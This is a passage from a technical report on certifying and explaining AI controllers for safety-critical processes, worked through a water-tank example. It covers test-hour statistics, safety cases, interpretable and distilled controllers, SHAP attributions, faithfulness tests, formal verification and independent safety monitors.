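To have 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, the test must be long enough that a system at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours

The test requires 3 billion flight hours, which would take a fleet of 10,000 aircraft 100 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. According to Boeing figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, all Western-built commercial jets together flew 1.26 billion hours from 1959 to 2014, less than half of what the test requires.

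Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. They thought the equipment's cost would rarely allow more than ten copies, and with ten the expected wait is about 114,000 years.

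Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side and asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, they derived the probability that it will run for another t hours after T hours without failure:

P = T / (T + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer should give it even odds of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. The observer can expect much more only with good reason to trust the system from before the test began.

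Finding and fixing faults during testing does not save enough time. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each remaining one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the fault records of six experimental programs to the point where each would meet their reliability target. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach that target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

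### What the sum assumes

The three-billion-hour figure is the best case. It assumes no failures, and a single one would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Someone must also recognise every failure, which is hard when a bad valve setting does no harm that day. The software must stay the same, because after an update the maker needs a separate argument for counting the old hours. Most importantly, test conditions must resemble those in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for a different environment.

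Simulation solves the shortage of test hours. If 10,000 copies of the software each run at 100 times real speed, they complete three billion simulated hours in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that faster and cheaper computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but argues that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the tank simulator omits a kind of pipe failure that would make the AI flood the tank every year. Running the simulator for longer would not reduce that chance.

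The limit also depends on the target. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that makes only one decision a day could reach their target after 1.3 years of accelerated testing, though they considered this optimistic. Less demanding targets are easier to verify. If the target for an insulin pump is at most one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one per century for each wearer, three million hours without such a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the pump meets it. A thousand wearers would accumulate those hours in about four months. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini deny that they had set a single numerical limit for all software.

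Authorities approved flight software for decades without a billion hours of evidence. Aviation's numerical target did not apply to software faults, and regulators accepted disciplined development instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail next time, which is far higher than one in a billion. Some engineers used the same mathematics to defend the regulators, arguing that they are right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate. Conventional approval relied on people understanding the code, and much of that understanding is lost with a trained model.

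### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It consists of a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) says the evidence can come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or mathematical analysis. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the nuclear, defence, and oil and gas industries use safety cases, which are especially useful for new kinds of system that established methods do not fit.

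Suppose the maker of the tank's AI claims that the tank will overflow less than once in a billion hours. It adds a float switch that cuts off the inflow at 2.9 metres, without any help from the AI. The argument could run as follows:

- The AI lets the water reach 2.9 metres less than once in 10,000 hours. The evidence is a trial of 30,000 hours in which this never happened, which ten identical tanks could complete in about four months.
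- The switch fails less than once in 100,000 uses. The evidence is the service record of the same model of switch in other plants.
- An overflow requires both to fail, so the rate is below 1/10,000 × 1/100,000, or one in a billion hours.

The multiplication is the weak point because it is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. If the AI misjudges the outflow mainly in freezing weather, and ice can jam the switch, then the switch is most likely to fail when it is most needed. The claim could therefore be false even if both pieces of evidence are accurate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats this as its main concern, because claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them create only an appearance of assurance.

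The wording of the evidence also matters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) examines a safety case based on random tests and finds the claim "passed N tests" too loose, because a maker could write it after a failure in the first week followed by N successes. The paper replaces it with a claim of N successive failure-free tests and no other failures.

A simple guard such as the float switch also makes safety less dependent on understanding the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that the classical approach requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore prefer to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers understand. The Yokkaichi plant did this by keeping its interlocks and emergency shutdown. This approach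 works less well when the guard has to recognise a pedestrian, because the guard may then need a learned model of its own.

The value of a safety case also depends on who reads it, because a developer who has spent three years on the tank's AI may never think of the ice. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes the most common practical use of these cases as conveying the developer's confidence to a regulator or another outside body, and warns that they are weaker when developers assess their own work.

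### EASA's questions for authorities

EASA's September 2026 paper lists questions for early talks between authorities and companies. The list is a good inventory of what a regulator needs to know. The table condenses it and adds invented answers for the tank.

| Area | EASA's questions | A possible answer for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function and operational context | What task does the system support, and what can it influence? Where does its domain end, and what should nobody use it for? | It sets the inlet valve to hold 2 metres. It is for levels between 1 and 3 metres, and not for emergency draining. |
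| Safety impact and assurance | What risk does the AI introduce? Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how does it connect to the safety assessment? | Overflow. The safety case uses the 30,000-hour trial and tests with failed sensors and burst pipes. |
| AI assurance | How did the maker select, label and protect the data? How did it verify performance, generalisation and robustness? | Engineers used three years of plant records, including a drought, and kept a fourth year for testing. |
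| Human role | How does the design handle alerts, explanations, override and training? Is the role realistic when things go wrong, and who is responsible? | An alarm sounds at 2.6 metres. The operator can take over the valve and practises this every month. |
| Operational monitoring | How will anyone detect worse performance, changed data, cyber threats, misuse or unexpected behaviour? | The plant compares the outflow with the training data every week. |
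| Authority capability and access | What expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence does the authority need? What can it review itself? | Inspectors can use the simulator and the logs. An outside laboratory reviews the training code. |

Explanations appear only once, under the human role. The questions about the model concern data and measured behaviour, and none is about why the model produces a given output. But EASA lists transparency and explainability among its broader themes, and says authorities are among those who need information about the system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs.

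The monitoring questions cover the period after approval. If a new factory starts drawing water from the tank in sudden bursts, the AI may be working in conditions missing from its training data, even though its software has not changed. The last row is about the regulator itself. A regulator without machine learning specialists could receive every document on the list and still be unable to judge them.

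### Records that investigators can replay

An investigator starts with a single past event, such as a tank overflow, and has months to find out why it happened. A record detailed enough to replay the event is more useful for this than an explanation written afterwards.

Traceability already requires the sensor readings and the model version. To replay the overflow, the investigator would also need the valve commands, the alarms on the operator's screen, the operator's actions and the software's internal memory. Even a PID controller can open the valve differently at the same water level on different days because of its integral term, and so can a learned controller with memory. If the model is fixed and contains no random element, a complete record lets the investigator reproduce the fatal command exactly, then change one reading at a time to see which ones mattered. At one entry a second,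 the log grows by 86,400 short lines a day, which are easy to store, though a system that steers by camera produces far more data.

Replay may show what triggered the failure, but the investigator must also find out how far the problem extends. Delseny and colleagues write that, for fully autonomous systems, an explanation after an accident should help establish both the root cause and the scope of the failure, and that the scope is hard to find because it arises inside the training process. An engineer who finds the faulty line in ordinary code can usually work out which inputs reach it, but with a trained network, the engineer has to search for other conditions that produce the same bad command and can't be sure of having found them all.

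Before the regulator lets the other tanks restart, it needs evidence that retraining the network has fixed the fault without creating another. Retraining can change thousands of numbers in the network at once, including those behind responses that used to be good. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even a fix to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that the only way they could see to rule this out was another long run without failure.

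### Whether the regulator must understand the model

People who build and certify these systems disagree about whether a regulator needs explanations of the model. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports both views from 36 interviews with people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Some favoured black-box testing, in which the authority runs the model on test cases the maker has never seen and needs to know only how well the system performs. Others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. Only two of the 36 were certification engineers, so the interviews mostly show what companies expect of regulators, not what regulators want.

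Hidden tests are valuable because the maker cannot tune the model to pass them. But the same statistics that gave the three billion hours apply to them too. If a model passes n independent cases without error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 hidden cases, that is 3 in 10,000, so a controller that decides once a second could still make a wrong decision about once an hour. The authority also needs fresh cases for each attempt, because a maker who fails learns something about the test.

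Explanations can reveal faults that hidden tests miss. If the authority's photographs have the same snowy backgrounds as the maker's, only someone who examines what the software responds to will notice the problem. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares this to inspecting a structure, which examines how something holds together as well as how it has performed. It proposes checking explanations against physical laws. For example, opening the tank's valve when outflow rises is consistent with the conservation of mass, but a finding that the AI opens it on Tuesdays would fail the check, even if Tuesdays were busy in the training data.

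It is hard to know whether the explanation is true. Delseny and colleagues accept that a precise and correct account of a model's behaviour would help an authority assess the model, but they found no guarantee that anyone could produce such an account and no adequate method of showing that it was correct. They left open how far certification needs explainability. Two of the experts in Fresz and colleagues' study pointed out that certifiers check whether the maker's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence itself is correct. A maker could therefore submit a false explanation without knowing it, and the present process has no step for catching the error.

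Some of those 15 experts expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because performance thresholds matter more or because explanation methods are not reliable enough. The others, especially those who had used explanations to find faults, wanted them included, but often only as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and mathematical proof. Decker and colleagues also concluded that explanations cannot support a safety claim on their own.

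The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because explanations are much better at exposing a fault than at showing that there is none. If an explanation suggests that the software relies on snow, the regulator can test it on huskies photographed on grass and refuse approval if it fails. The test takes little effort, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong. A thousand sensible-looking explanations are much weaker evidence that the software has no fault, since the model may handle the next input badly. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for explanations when deciding what to test, but little reason to accept them in place of the tests.

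## Methods for explaining an AI controller and whom each serves

Engineers have many ways to explain an AI controller, and a few ways to limit the harm it can do when nobody can explain it. An explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what produced the output. Operators can often work with a rough explanation, because they soon see from the valve and the level on the screen where it was wrong. Regulators have to judge valve movements that have not happened yet, so a rough explanation may lead them to approve something dangerous.

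### Controllers that people can read

The most direct method is to use a controller that needs no separate explanation. One kind is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree for the water tank could have three rules:

- If the level is above 2.2 metres, close the valve.
- If the level is below 1.8 metres, open the valve to 70%.
- Otherwise, open the valve to 40%.

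Operators can use these rules to predict the next valve movement. A reviewer can trace each rule to a requirement and see at once that the tree ignores the outflow.

A formula can also be readable, as PID control shows. In symbolic regression, software searches for a short equation that fits a set of data or the behaviour of a trained model. *Explainable AI* describes two ways of searching. Genetic programming builds equations by combining simple operations, while sparse regression starts with a library of possible terms and keeps as few as it can. For the tank, sparse regression might start with twenty terms and end with this:

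opening = 40 + 50 × (shortfall in metres) + 2 × (outflow − 12)

If the outflow is in litres per second, an operator can read from the last term that each extra litre per second opens the valve by 2 percentage points.

Model predictive control is readable in a different sense. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, write the calculation in this general form:

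choose u₀, …, u_N₋₁ to minimise F(x_N) + Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k), summed from k = 0 to N − 1,

subject to x_k₊₁ = f(x_k, u_k) and g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0

For the tank, x_k is the level at step k and u_k is the valve opening. The function f predicts the next level, and g contains the limits, such as a maximum of 2.8 metres. The cost ℓ could be the squared distance from the 2-metre target, and F applies a similar cost to the last step. The software carries out only the first valve movement, then measures the level and calculates again. A regulator can read the aim, the model and the limits, and an operator can look at the planned movements, although nobody could follow the arithmetic by eye.

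The limits protect the tank only if the model predicts the level correctly. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Shahab, Destro and Braatz, 2025) describes a study of antibody production that compared a purely data-driven model with one containing material balance equations. Researchers fitted both models to low-yield production runs and tested them on high-yield runs. The data-driven model's error grew by 50 to 80%, while the other model's error grew by only 5 to 10%. Including known physics can therefore make a model more reliable outside the conditions in its data, which matters to a regulator deciding how wide a range of conditions to approve.

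Detailed models of chemical reactors can also be too slow to solve in real time, according to Brandner and Lucia. Plants that make products in batches often follow a written recipe instead. In their example, the recipe for a tank is to run the feed pump at a set rate until the water reaches a set level, wait for a set time, then open the outlet until the level falls below another value. Brandner and Lucia kept the structure of such a recipe for a simulated polymer reactor and used reinforcement learning to choose its 14 numbers. None of the 50 test batches broke a safety or quality limit, and on average they finished more than an hour sooner than batches run on a recipe with fixed numbers.

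Of 288 neural controllers trained to set the reactor's inputs directly, only 58 finished all 50 batches, and the best one broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through. The recipe is not completely readable, though, because a neural network still chooses its 14 numbers. An operator can see that the software will fill the reactor to a certain mass, but not why it chose that mass. This is less of a problem for a regulator, because experts can approve a safe range for each number.

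### Imitating a complex controller with a simple one

A maker who already has a neural controller can fit a decision tree to its behaviour, a process called distillation. Engineers run the controller in a simulator, record the measurements and its action at each step, and fit the tree to those pairs. One simulated day at the tank provides 86,400 pairs.

With plain copying, a small mistake by the tree may take the water to a level that the neural controller never allowed, where the tree has no examples to follow. The DAgger method lets the tree control the simulator and records what the neural controller would have done at each level the tree reaches. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that DAgger worked better than plain copying on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

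*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) describes distilling a neural heat pump controller into decision trees. The controller chooses one of five power levels based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. A full tree has the same number of questions on every branch. The paper's method adds a question only where the tree differs most from the neural controller, which produces uneven trees of up to 31 questions. In a two-week simulation, uneven trees with enough questions came closer to the neural controller's results than full trees of the same size.

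A tree can also miss most of what a controller does. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained a neural controller to charge and discharge the battery of an office building with solar panels. On the building's recorded data, the neural controller earned €568 more than the existing control system, while a tree fitted to its decisions earned only €29 more than the existing system.

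Some of that loss came from simplifying the available actions. The neural controller could set any current from −60 to +60 amperes, while the tree could only charge, discharge or do nothing. The tree's main rule, to discharge when the battery is more than 90% full, gives a building manager a fair idea of how the controller behaves. But it leaves out most of what made the controller profitable, which Butt and colleagues attribute to its use of forecasts.

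### Why 98% agreement may not be enough

Suppose the three-rule tree matches the tank's neural controller in 98% of decisions. At one decision a second, it is wrong 1,728 times a day:

86,400 × 0.02 = 1,728

That is about 29 minutes in total. An operator may never notice the mismatches if each lasts only a second or two, as might happen when the level crosses 1.8 metres and the tree switches to 70% slightly before the neural controller does. The operator uses the tree to know roughly what to expect, and the screen shows what the valve is actually doing.

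The table compares two trees that both agree with the neural controller 98% of the time. A regulator would want to know when they disagree with it. On an average day, the tank spends 86 seconds above 2.8 metres, where it is close to overflowing.

| Water level | Seconds per day | Mismatches, tree A | Mismatches, tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 m | 4,300 | 80 | 80 |
| 1.8 to 2.8 m | 82,014 | 1,648 | 1,562 |
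| Above 2.8 m | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Total | 86,400 | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Tree B is wrong every time the tank is nearly full. Its rules close the valve, but the neural controller may be holding it open at 60%. A regulator who approved the neural controller after reading tree B would have approved rules that the plant does not use. The tree could also mislead an operator during those 86 seconds, but the operator can see the valve and shut it.

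A higher overall score does not solve this unless it is extremely high. If the tank spends a share p of its time in dangerous states and the tree is wrong in a share m of all decisions, the tree's error rate in the dangerous states could be as high as m/p, up to a maximum of 100%. Here p is 0.001. To guarantee from the overall score alone that the tree is wrong in no more than 1% of dangerous states, m would have to be at most

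0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The tree would have to agree with the neural controller 99.999% of the time, which allows less than one mismatch a day. It is much easier to start the simulator in thousands of nearly full states and measure agreement there, but someone still has to know which states are dangerous.

The other solution is to control the valve with the tree instead of the neural controller. The tree is then a completely faithful explanation because it is the controller, but it may control the tank less well.

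### The price of a readable controller

People disagree about how much performance a readable controller loses. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that tree programs matched the neural controllers they were distilled from, and that people could read and edit them. Some later results support this. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees with up to 1,024 end points to ten neural controllers. On most tasks, the tree did about as well as the original. In one simulated moon landing, the tree scored 233 points and the neural controller scored 149, possibly because the neural controller had learned quirks of its training runs that the simpler tree did not copy.

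The same experiments also provide evidence for the other side. The tree scored 5,023 against 8,898 for a simulated running robot and 1,815 against 3,917 for a walking robot, and the battery tree lost even more.

In the broadest comparison, Kohler and colleagues distilled neural controllers into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. The best balance of readability and performance came from a tree in the video game Pong and from a small network in a moon-landing task. None of the simpler policies could solve Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs. They concluded that the best type of policy depends on the task, and found that the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be.

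The dispute is partly about what counts as readable. A balanced tree with 1,024 end points contains 1,023 questions, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but any one decision takes only ten. Kohler and colleagues therefore used two stand-ins for readability: the time a computer needs to work out one action and the size of the whole program. Trees did well on time, but small networks could be more compact. An operator following one decision benefits from a short path through the tree, while a regulator reviewing the whole policy cares more about its total size.

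Shortening a tree brings back the problem of rare states. Ringer and Tokic removed the branches that their test runs used least, and found that some rarely used branches were crucial to performance. They therefore ran the policy again after each cut and rejected cuts that lowered the score too much. But if no simulated run includes a burst pipe, the branch that handles burst pipes looks useless, and removing it doesn't lower the score.

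These results suggest that, for a process with few inputs, such as the tank, a regulator can fairly ask the maker to show how much better the neural controller performs than the best readable one. They do not support requiring all safety-critical controllers to be readable, or assuming that readable ones always perform worse.

### Scores for each input's influence

Many tools leave the controller as it is and give each input a score for its influence on the output. The best known, SHAP, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among several people. For n inputs, the score of input i is

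φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. To find v(S), the software gives the inputs in S their actual values, sets the rest to a baseline such as their usual values, and runs the controller. The formula gives the average change that input i makes across all possible orders of adding the inputs.

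Suppose the baseline is a level of 2 metres and an outflow of 12 litres per second. The level has now dropped to 1.8 metres, the outflow has risen to 16, and the neural controller has opened the valve to 65%. Engineers run it for all four combinations:

| Inputs at their actual values | Valve opening |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Level only | 50% |
| Outflow only | 48% |
| Both | 65% |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each counts for half:

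φ(level) = ½ × (50 − 40) + ½ × (65 − 48) = 13.5

φ(outflow) = ½ × (48 − 40) + ½ × (65 − 50) = 11.5

The scores add up to 25, the number of percentage points the valve has opened. An operator might see two bars of nearly equal length, one for the low level and one for the high outflow.

The baseline strongly affects the scores. If the engineers use the normal outflow for the time of day, 16 litres per second, as the baseline, the outflow scores zero and the level scores 17, although neither the controller nor the tank has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists an unstated baseline among the common reasons such scores fail. A regulator should ask which baseline the maker used, and an operator's display should explain what "more than usual" means.

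The number of combinations also doubles with each added input. The battery controller has 21 inputs, so each decision has 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. Practical tools therefore use approximations.

Heat maps often use the gradient, which takes less computation and measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. For a camera image, the software colours each pixel by its gradient or a related score, and for a controller with a few sensors, it can draw a bar for each sensor. Gradients fail when the output has reached a limit. If the level is so low that the valve is fully open, a drop of another centimetre can't open it further, so the level's gradient is zero even though the low level is the reason the valve is open.

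In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) explained an AI that steers one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. They used gradients to estimate how much each input influenced the AI's decisions and showed the results as bars. The bars for the zone's coordinates were longest when the aircraft was close to the zone, and the bar for the distance to the destination grew as the aircraft neared the destination. They interpret this as a shift in the AI's priority from safety to reaching the destination.

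That interpretation is plausible, but the gradients are weak evidence for it. In this set-up the zone always sits in the middle of the grid, so the AI could not have learned how to respond to a change in the zone's coordinates. The long bars show how the AI's output would change if the zone moved, which never happened in training.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) combined several methods to explain a controller they had trained for a tool factory's compressed-air system. On a typical day of recorded demand, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. Shapley scores and gradients both ranked air pressure as the most important input, which makes physical sense. In one set-up with three compressors, the Shapley scores ranked one compressor's current output second,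 ahead of the next demand forecast, while the gradients reversed that order.

Bezold and colleagues also calculated Shapley scores for a barely trained version of the controller, and pressure no longer ranked first. Influence scores can therefore help a maker or regulator notice a badly trained controller.

The third method in that study was simpler. The researchers held the pressure at fixed values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to far more than the compressors could supply, and plotted the controller's response. Each point on the plot is faithful because it comes from running the controller itself. This method would suit a regulator well because it can include conditions that rarely occur in the factory, but the plot becomes hard to draw when many inputs matter at once.

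Butt and colleagues rejected Shapley scores for reinforcement learning, arguing that the scores are unstable because a policy depends on sequences of states and actions. Instead, they removed one input at a time, retrained the battery controller and compared the profits. Without the humidity reading, the best controller's profit fell from €568 to €33, but another type's profit rose from €223 to €342. Each result describes a newly trained controller, so it helps a maker decide which sensors to install but does not explain why the original controller charged the battery at noon.

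### Tests of whether the scores are true

Most early work judged these explanations by whether they looked sensible. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes two tests that showed how misleading this could be. In one of them, from 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of brain research to a simple microprocessor whose design was completely known. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised.

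In 2020, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested heat maps for AI systems that play Atari games. They used people's interpretations of the maps to predict what effect changes to a game would have, such as mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout. The predictions were often wrong, and the researchers concluded that heat maps are useful for forming ideas about what an AI does, but not for explaining it.

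Researchers have since built more tests with known answers. Maier and colleagues recreated the Atari console, which uses a version of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, in a form that works with gradient methods. Their recreation reproduces 64 games exactly, but so far they have only shown that such tests are feasible.

*WOMBAT* (2026) tests explanation methods on models that detect known groups of atoms in molecules. Gradient methods and a form of SHAP did far better than two popular alternatives, which mostly failed to beat random guessing. Even one of the better methods sometimes scored an irrelevant carbon atom higher than the group the model was detecting. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tested nine widely used methods on images, tables and time series, and also found significant limitations.

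When nobody knows the correct explanation, researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, for example by altering an input that the explanation scored as important and checking whether the output changes. *Position* (2026) cites a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 measures in which the measures often conflicted, so the rankings of the methods were unreliable.

*Feature salience* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such measures can reward giving high scores to "suppressors", inputs that only help the model cancel noise in another input. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads too high in hot weather and the neural controller uses a thermometer to correct for this. The thermometer reading influences the valve, so a high score for it is faithful, but an operator might wrongly conclude that hot weather is raising the water level.

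*DeepFaith* (2025) trained a neural network to produce explanations, using examples that had scored well on ten measures of faithfulness. The network then scored higher than other methods on the same ten measures. If the measures are wrong, its high scores may show only that it has learned to satisfy them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more carefully. Scores are faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the inputs, and if those changes are of a kind that the model was trained on. The no-fly zone example fails the second condition.

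This definition is useful to a regulator because a laboratory can test it. The laboratory could change the tank's outflow by 1 litre per second in a thousand simulated states and compare the valve's response with the prediction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises a further question for operators: whether a more correct explanation improves people's understanding.

### "Why this and not that?"

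People often ask for an explanation because they expected the system to do something else. Most of the air traffic controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study did so when an AI treated similar conflicts differently. A contrastive explanation compares what the system did with an alternative.

One way to explain why a controller took one action instead of another is to have software search for the smallest change in the inputs that would have led to the alternative. If the valve has opened to 60% and the operator expected 40%, the software might find that the valve would have stayed at 40% if the level had been 1.95 metres instead of 1.8. The software can check this by running the neural controller with the changed input, so the explanation is faithful for that one case.

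It can also simulate both actions and compare the results. With the valve at 40%, the level might fall by 3 centimetres a minute, from 1.8 to 1.5 metres in ten minutes. At 60%, it might rise by 1 centimetre a minute and reach 1.9 metres. The comparison can help an operator decide whether to step in. It shows why 60% is the better choice, but the neural controller may have chosen 60% for a different reason. For example, it might have reacted to a faulty outflow reading and chosen the right setting by luck.

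Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that answers such questions in ordinary language for a simulated process with four connected water tanks. A language model selects the right analysis, runs it and describes the resulting graphs. Users can ask about a particular pump voltage, a completely different control rule or a "more conservative" controller. For the last of these, the software moves the pump only part of the way towards each new setting:

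new setting = previous setting + α × (original controller's setting − previous setting)

If α is 0.3 and the original controller would raise a setting from 40 to 60, the cautious version goes to 46 first and then to about 50.

In one example, a tank's level briefly moved away from its target before moving towards it. The system simulated the opposite pump movements and showed that they would have reduced this effect in one tank but worsened it in another. An operator could learn from this that the odd movement was a reasonable compromise.

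With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the system chose the right type of analysis for about 97% of 90 test questions. That figure does not measure whether the final explanations were true, and Kim and colleagues judged their quality themselves. A regulator could use the same tool to look for weaknesses, but the answers cover only the cases someone thinks to ask about.

### Plans and feasible solutions

An operator can judge an action more easily when the display shows its predicted effect. Model predictive control already calculates a plan of future actions and their effects, so the display only has to draw the coming valve openings and the predicted level. The plan may change at the next step.

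A learned policy usually doesn't produce a plan. Brandner and Lucia point out that the action it computes gives no information about later decisions. To forecast its behavior, engineers have to run the policy forward in a simulator, as Kim and colleagues do. Kim and colleagues also split the expected reward by time and by goal, which in one case showed that the controller would first correct the level in one tank and then improve the levels in both.

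The forecast is only as accurate as the simulator. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) report in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that early learned controllers looked promising in simulation, but that the gap between simulation and a real university building was larger than they had expected. Plants can measure this gap by storing each forecast and comparing it with what happened. If the error grows, the operator has reason to rely less on the display, and the regulator has reason to suspect that the plant no longer matches the simulator in which the AI learned.

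Displays of feasible solutions, such as the drone's battery ellipse, are equally useful to an operator whether or not the AI has a plan. A regulator can check the limits a display is based on, but can't tell from the display which feasible action the AI will choose.

### Confidence estimates and domain alarms

Some methods help the operator judge how far to trust an output without explaining it. One is to train several neural controllers from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If five of them open the valve to between 58% and 62%, the situation is probably similar to those in their training, but if they range from 20% to 75%, it probably isn't. All five may still agree on a bad action if they learned from the same faulty simulator.

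A domain alarm checks whether the system has left its operational design domain. The simplest version for the tank sounds when the level leaves the range of 1 to 3 metres. This alarm can miss unfamiliar combinations of readings, such as a high level with a high outflow when the training data include each but never both together. A better alarm measures how far the current combination of readings is from the nearest one in the training data. Rare conditions need particular attention because AI models tend to fit common conditions closely and miss rare ones, according to *Explainable AI*.

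False alarms limit how useful this is to an operator. An alarm that checks once a second and is wrong 0.1% of the time gives about 86 false alarms a day. If the tank really leaves its domain twice a month, there are about 1,300 false alarms for every real one, and operators will soon ignore them all. Engineers can require ten unusual readings in a row before the alarm sounds. That removes most isolated errors, but if the level is rising by 20 centimetres a minute, the water rises another 3 centimetres during the delay.

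The regulator needs to know how many departures the alarm detects, how quickly it detects them and how often it is wrong. It also needs to know what happens after an alarm, because the alarm doesn't protect anyone if the operator has no safe way to take over.

### Proving what the controller cannot do

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested. Engineers describe a forbidden action, and a program called a solver either finds an input that produces it or proves that none exists.

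Take a neural network with only two units, where L is the level in metres and q is the outflow in litres per second:

opening = 50 × max(0, 2.8 − L) + 2 × max(0, q − 12)

At a tank level of 2 metres and a normal outflow of 10 litres per second, the controller opens the valve to 40%. The valve must be fully closed above 2.8 metres. Above that level, the first term is always zero, so every test with an outflow of 12 or less passes. A solver that searches outflows up to 20 finds the mistake, because at 20 the second term opens the valve to 16%. If the outflow sensor stuck at that reading and the real outflow stopped, the tank would overflow.

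Once the maker corrects the network, the solver can prove that no combination in the range opens the valve. If the maker retrains the network, engineers can run the same check again without repeating months of trials. Of the methods here, this comes closest to giving regulators what they need. Operators have little use for the proof but benefit from knowing its result, for example that the AI will never command an open valve above 2.8 metres.

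Large networks are hard to verify. Each unit in this kind of network is either active or at zero, so a network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers rule out many patterns at a time, but Kohler and colleagues found that verification still became much slower as networks grew, in line with the theory that the work increases exponentially. A solver can also rule out only the dangers that someone has thought of, and Kohler and colleagues consider it an open problem to choose questions that cover every risk. Their example for a moon lander is whether it would ever push itself downwards when it is already close to the ground.

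The proof also covers only the software's commands. It does not show that the valve will respond correctly or that the level sensor is accurate. To prove that the water stays below 3 metres, engineers would need to include a model of the tank, and the proof would hold only to the extent that the model was accurate.

### A safety monitor that can override the AI

A safety monitor is a simple, separate part of the system that checks the process or the AI's commands and takes over if they become dangerous. The float switch in the tank's safety case is one example. The monitor has to act early enough for its action to work. Suppose the water can rise by at most 20 centimetres a minute, the valve takes 24 seconds to close and the level reading may be 2 centimetres too low. After the command to close, the water could rise by

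20 × 24/60 = 8 centimetres

Adding the possible sensor error gives 10 centimetres, so a monitor that has to keep the water below 3 metres must act by the time it reaches 2.9 metres. A regulator can check that calculation in a few minutes without understanding the neural controller. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach to trusting the learned model.

The battery controller has a similar protection. If it tries to charge or discharge the battery beyond its limits, Butt and colleagues' software leaves the battery idle and penalizes the AI, so that it learns to avoid such actions.

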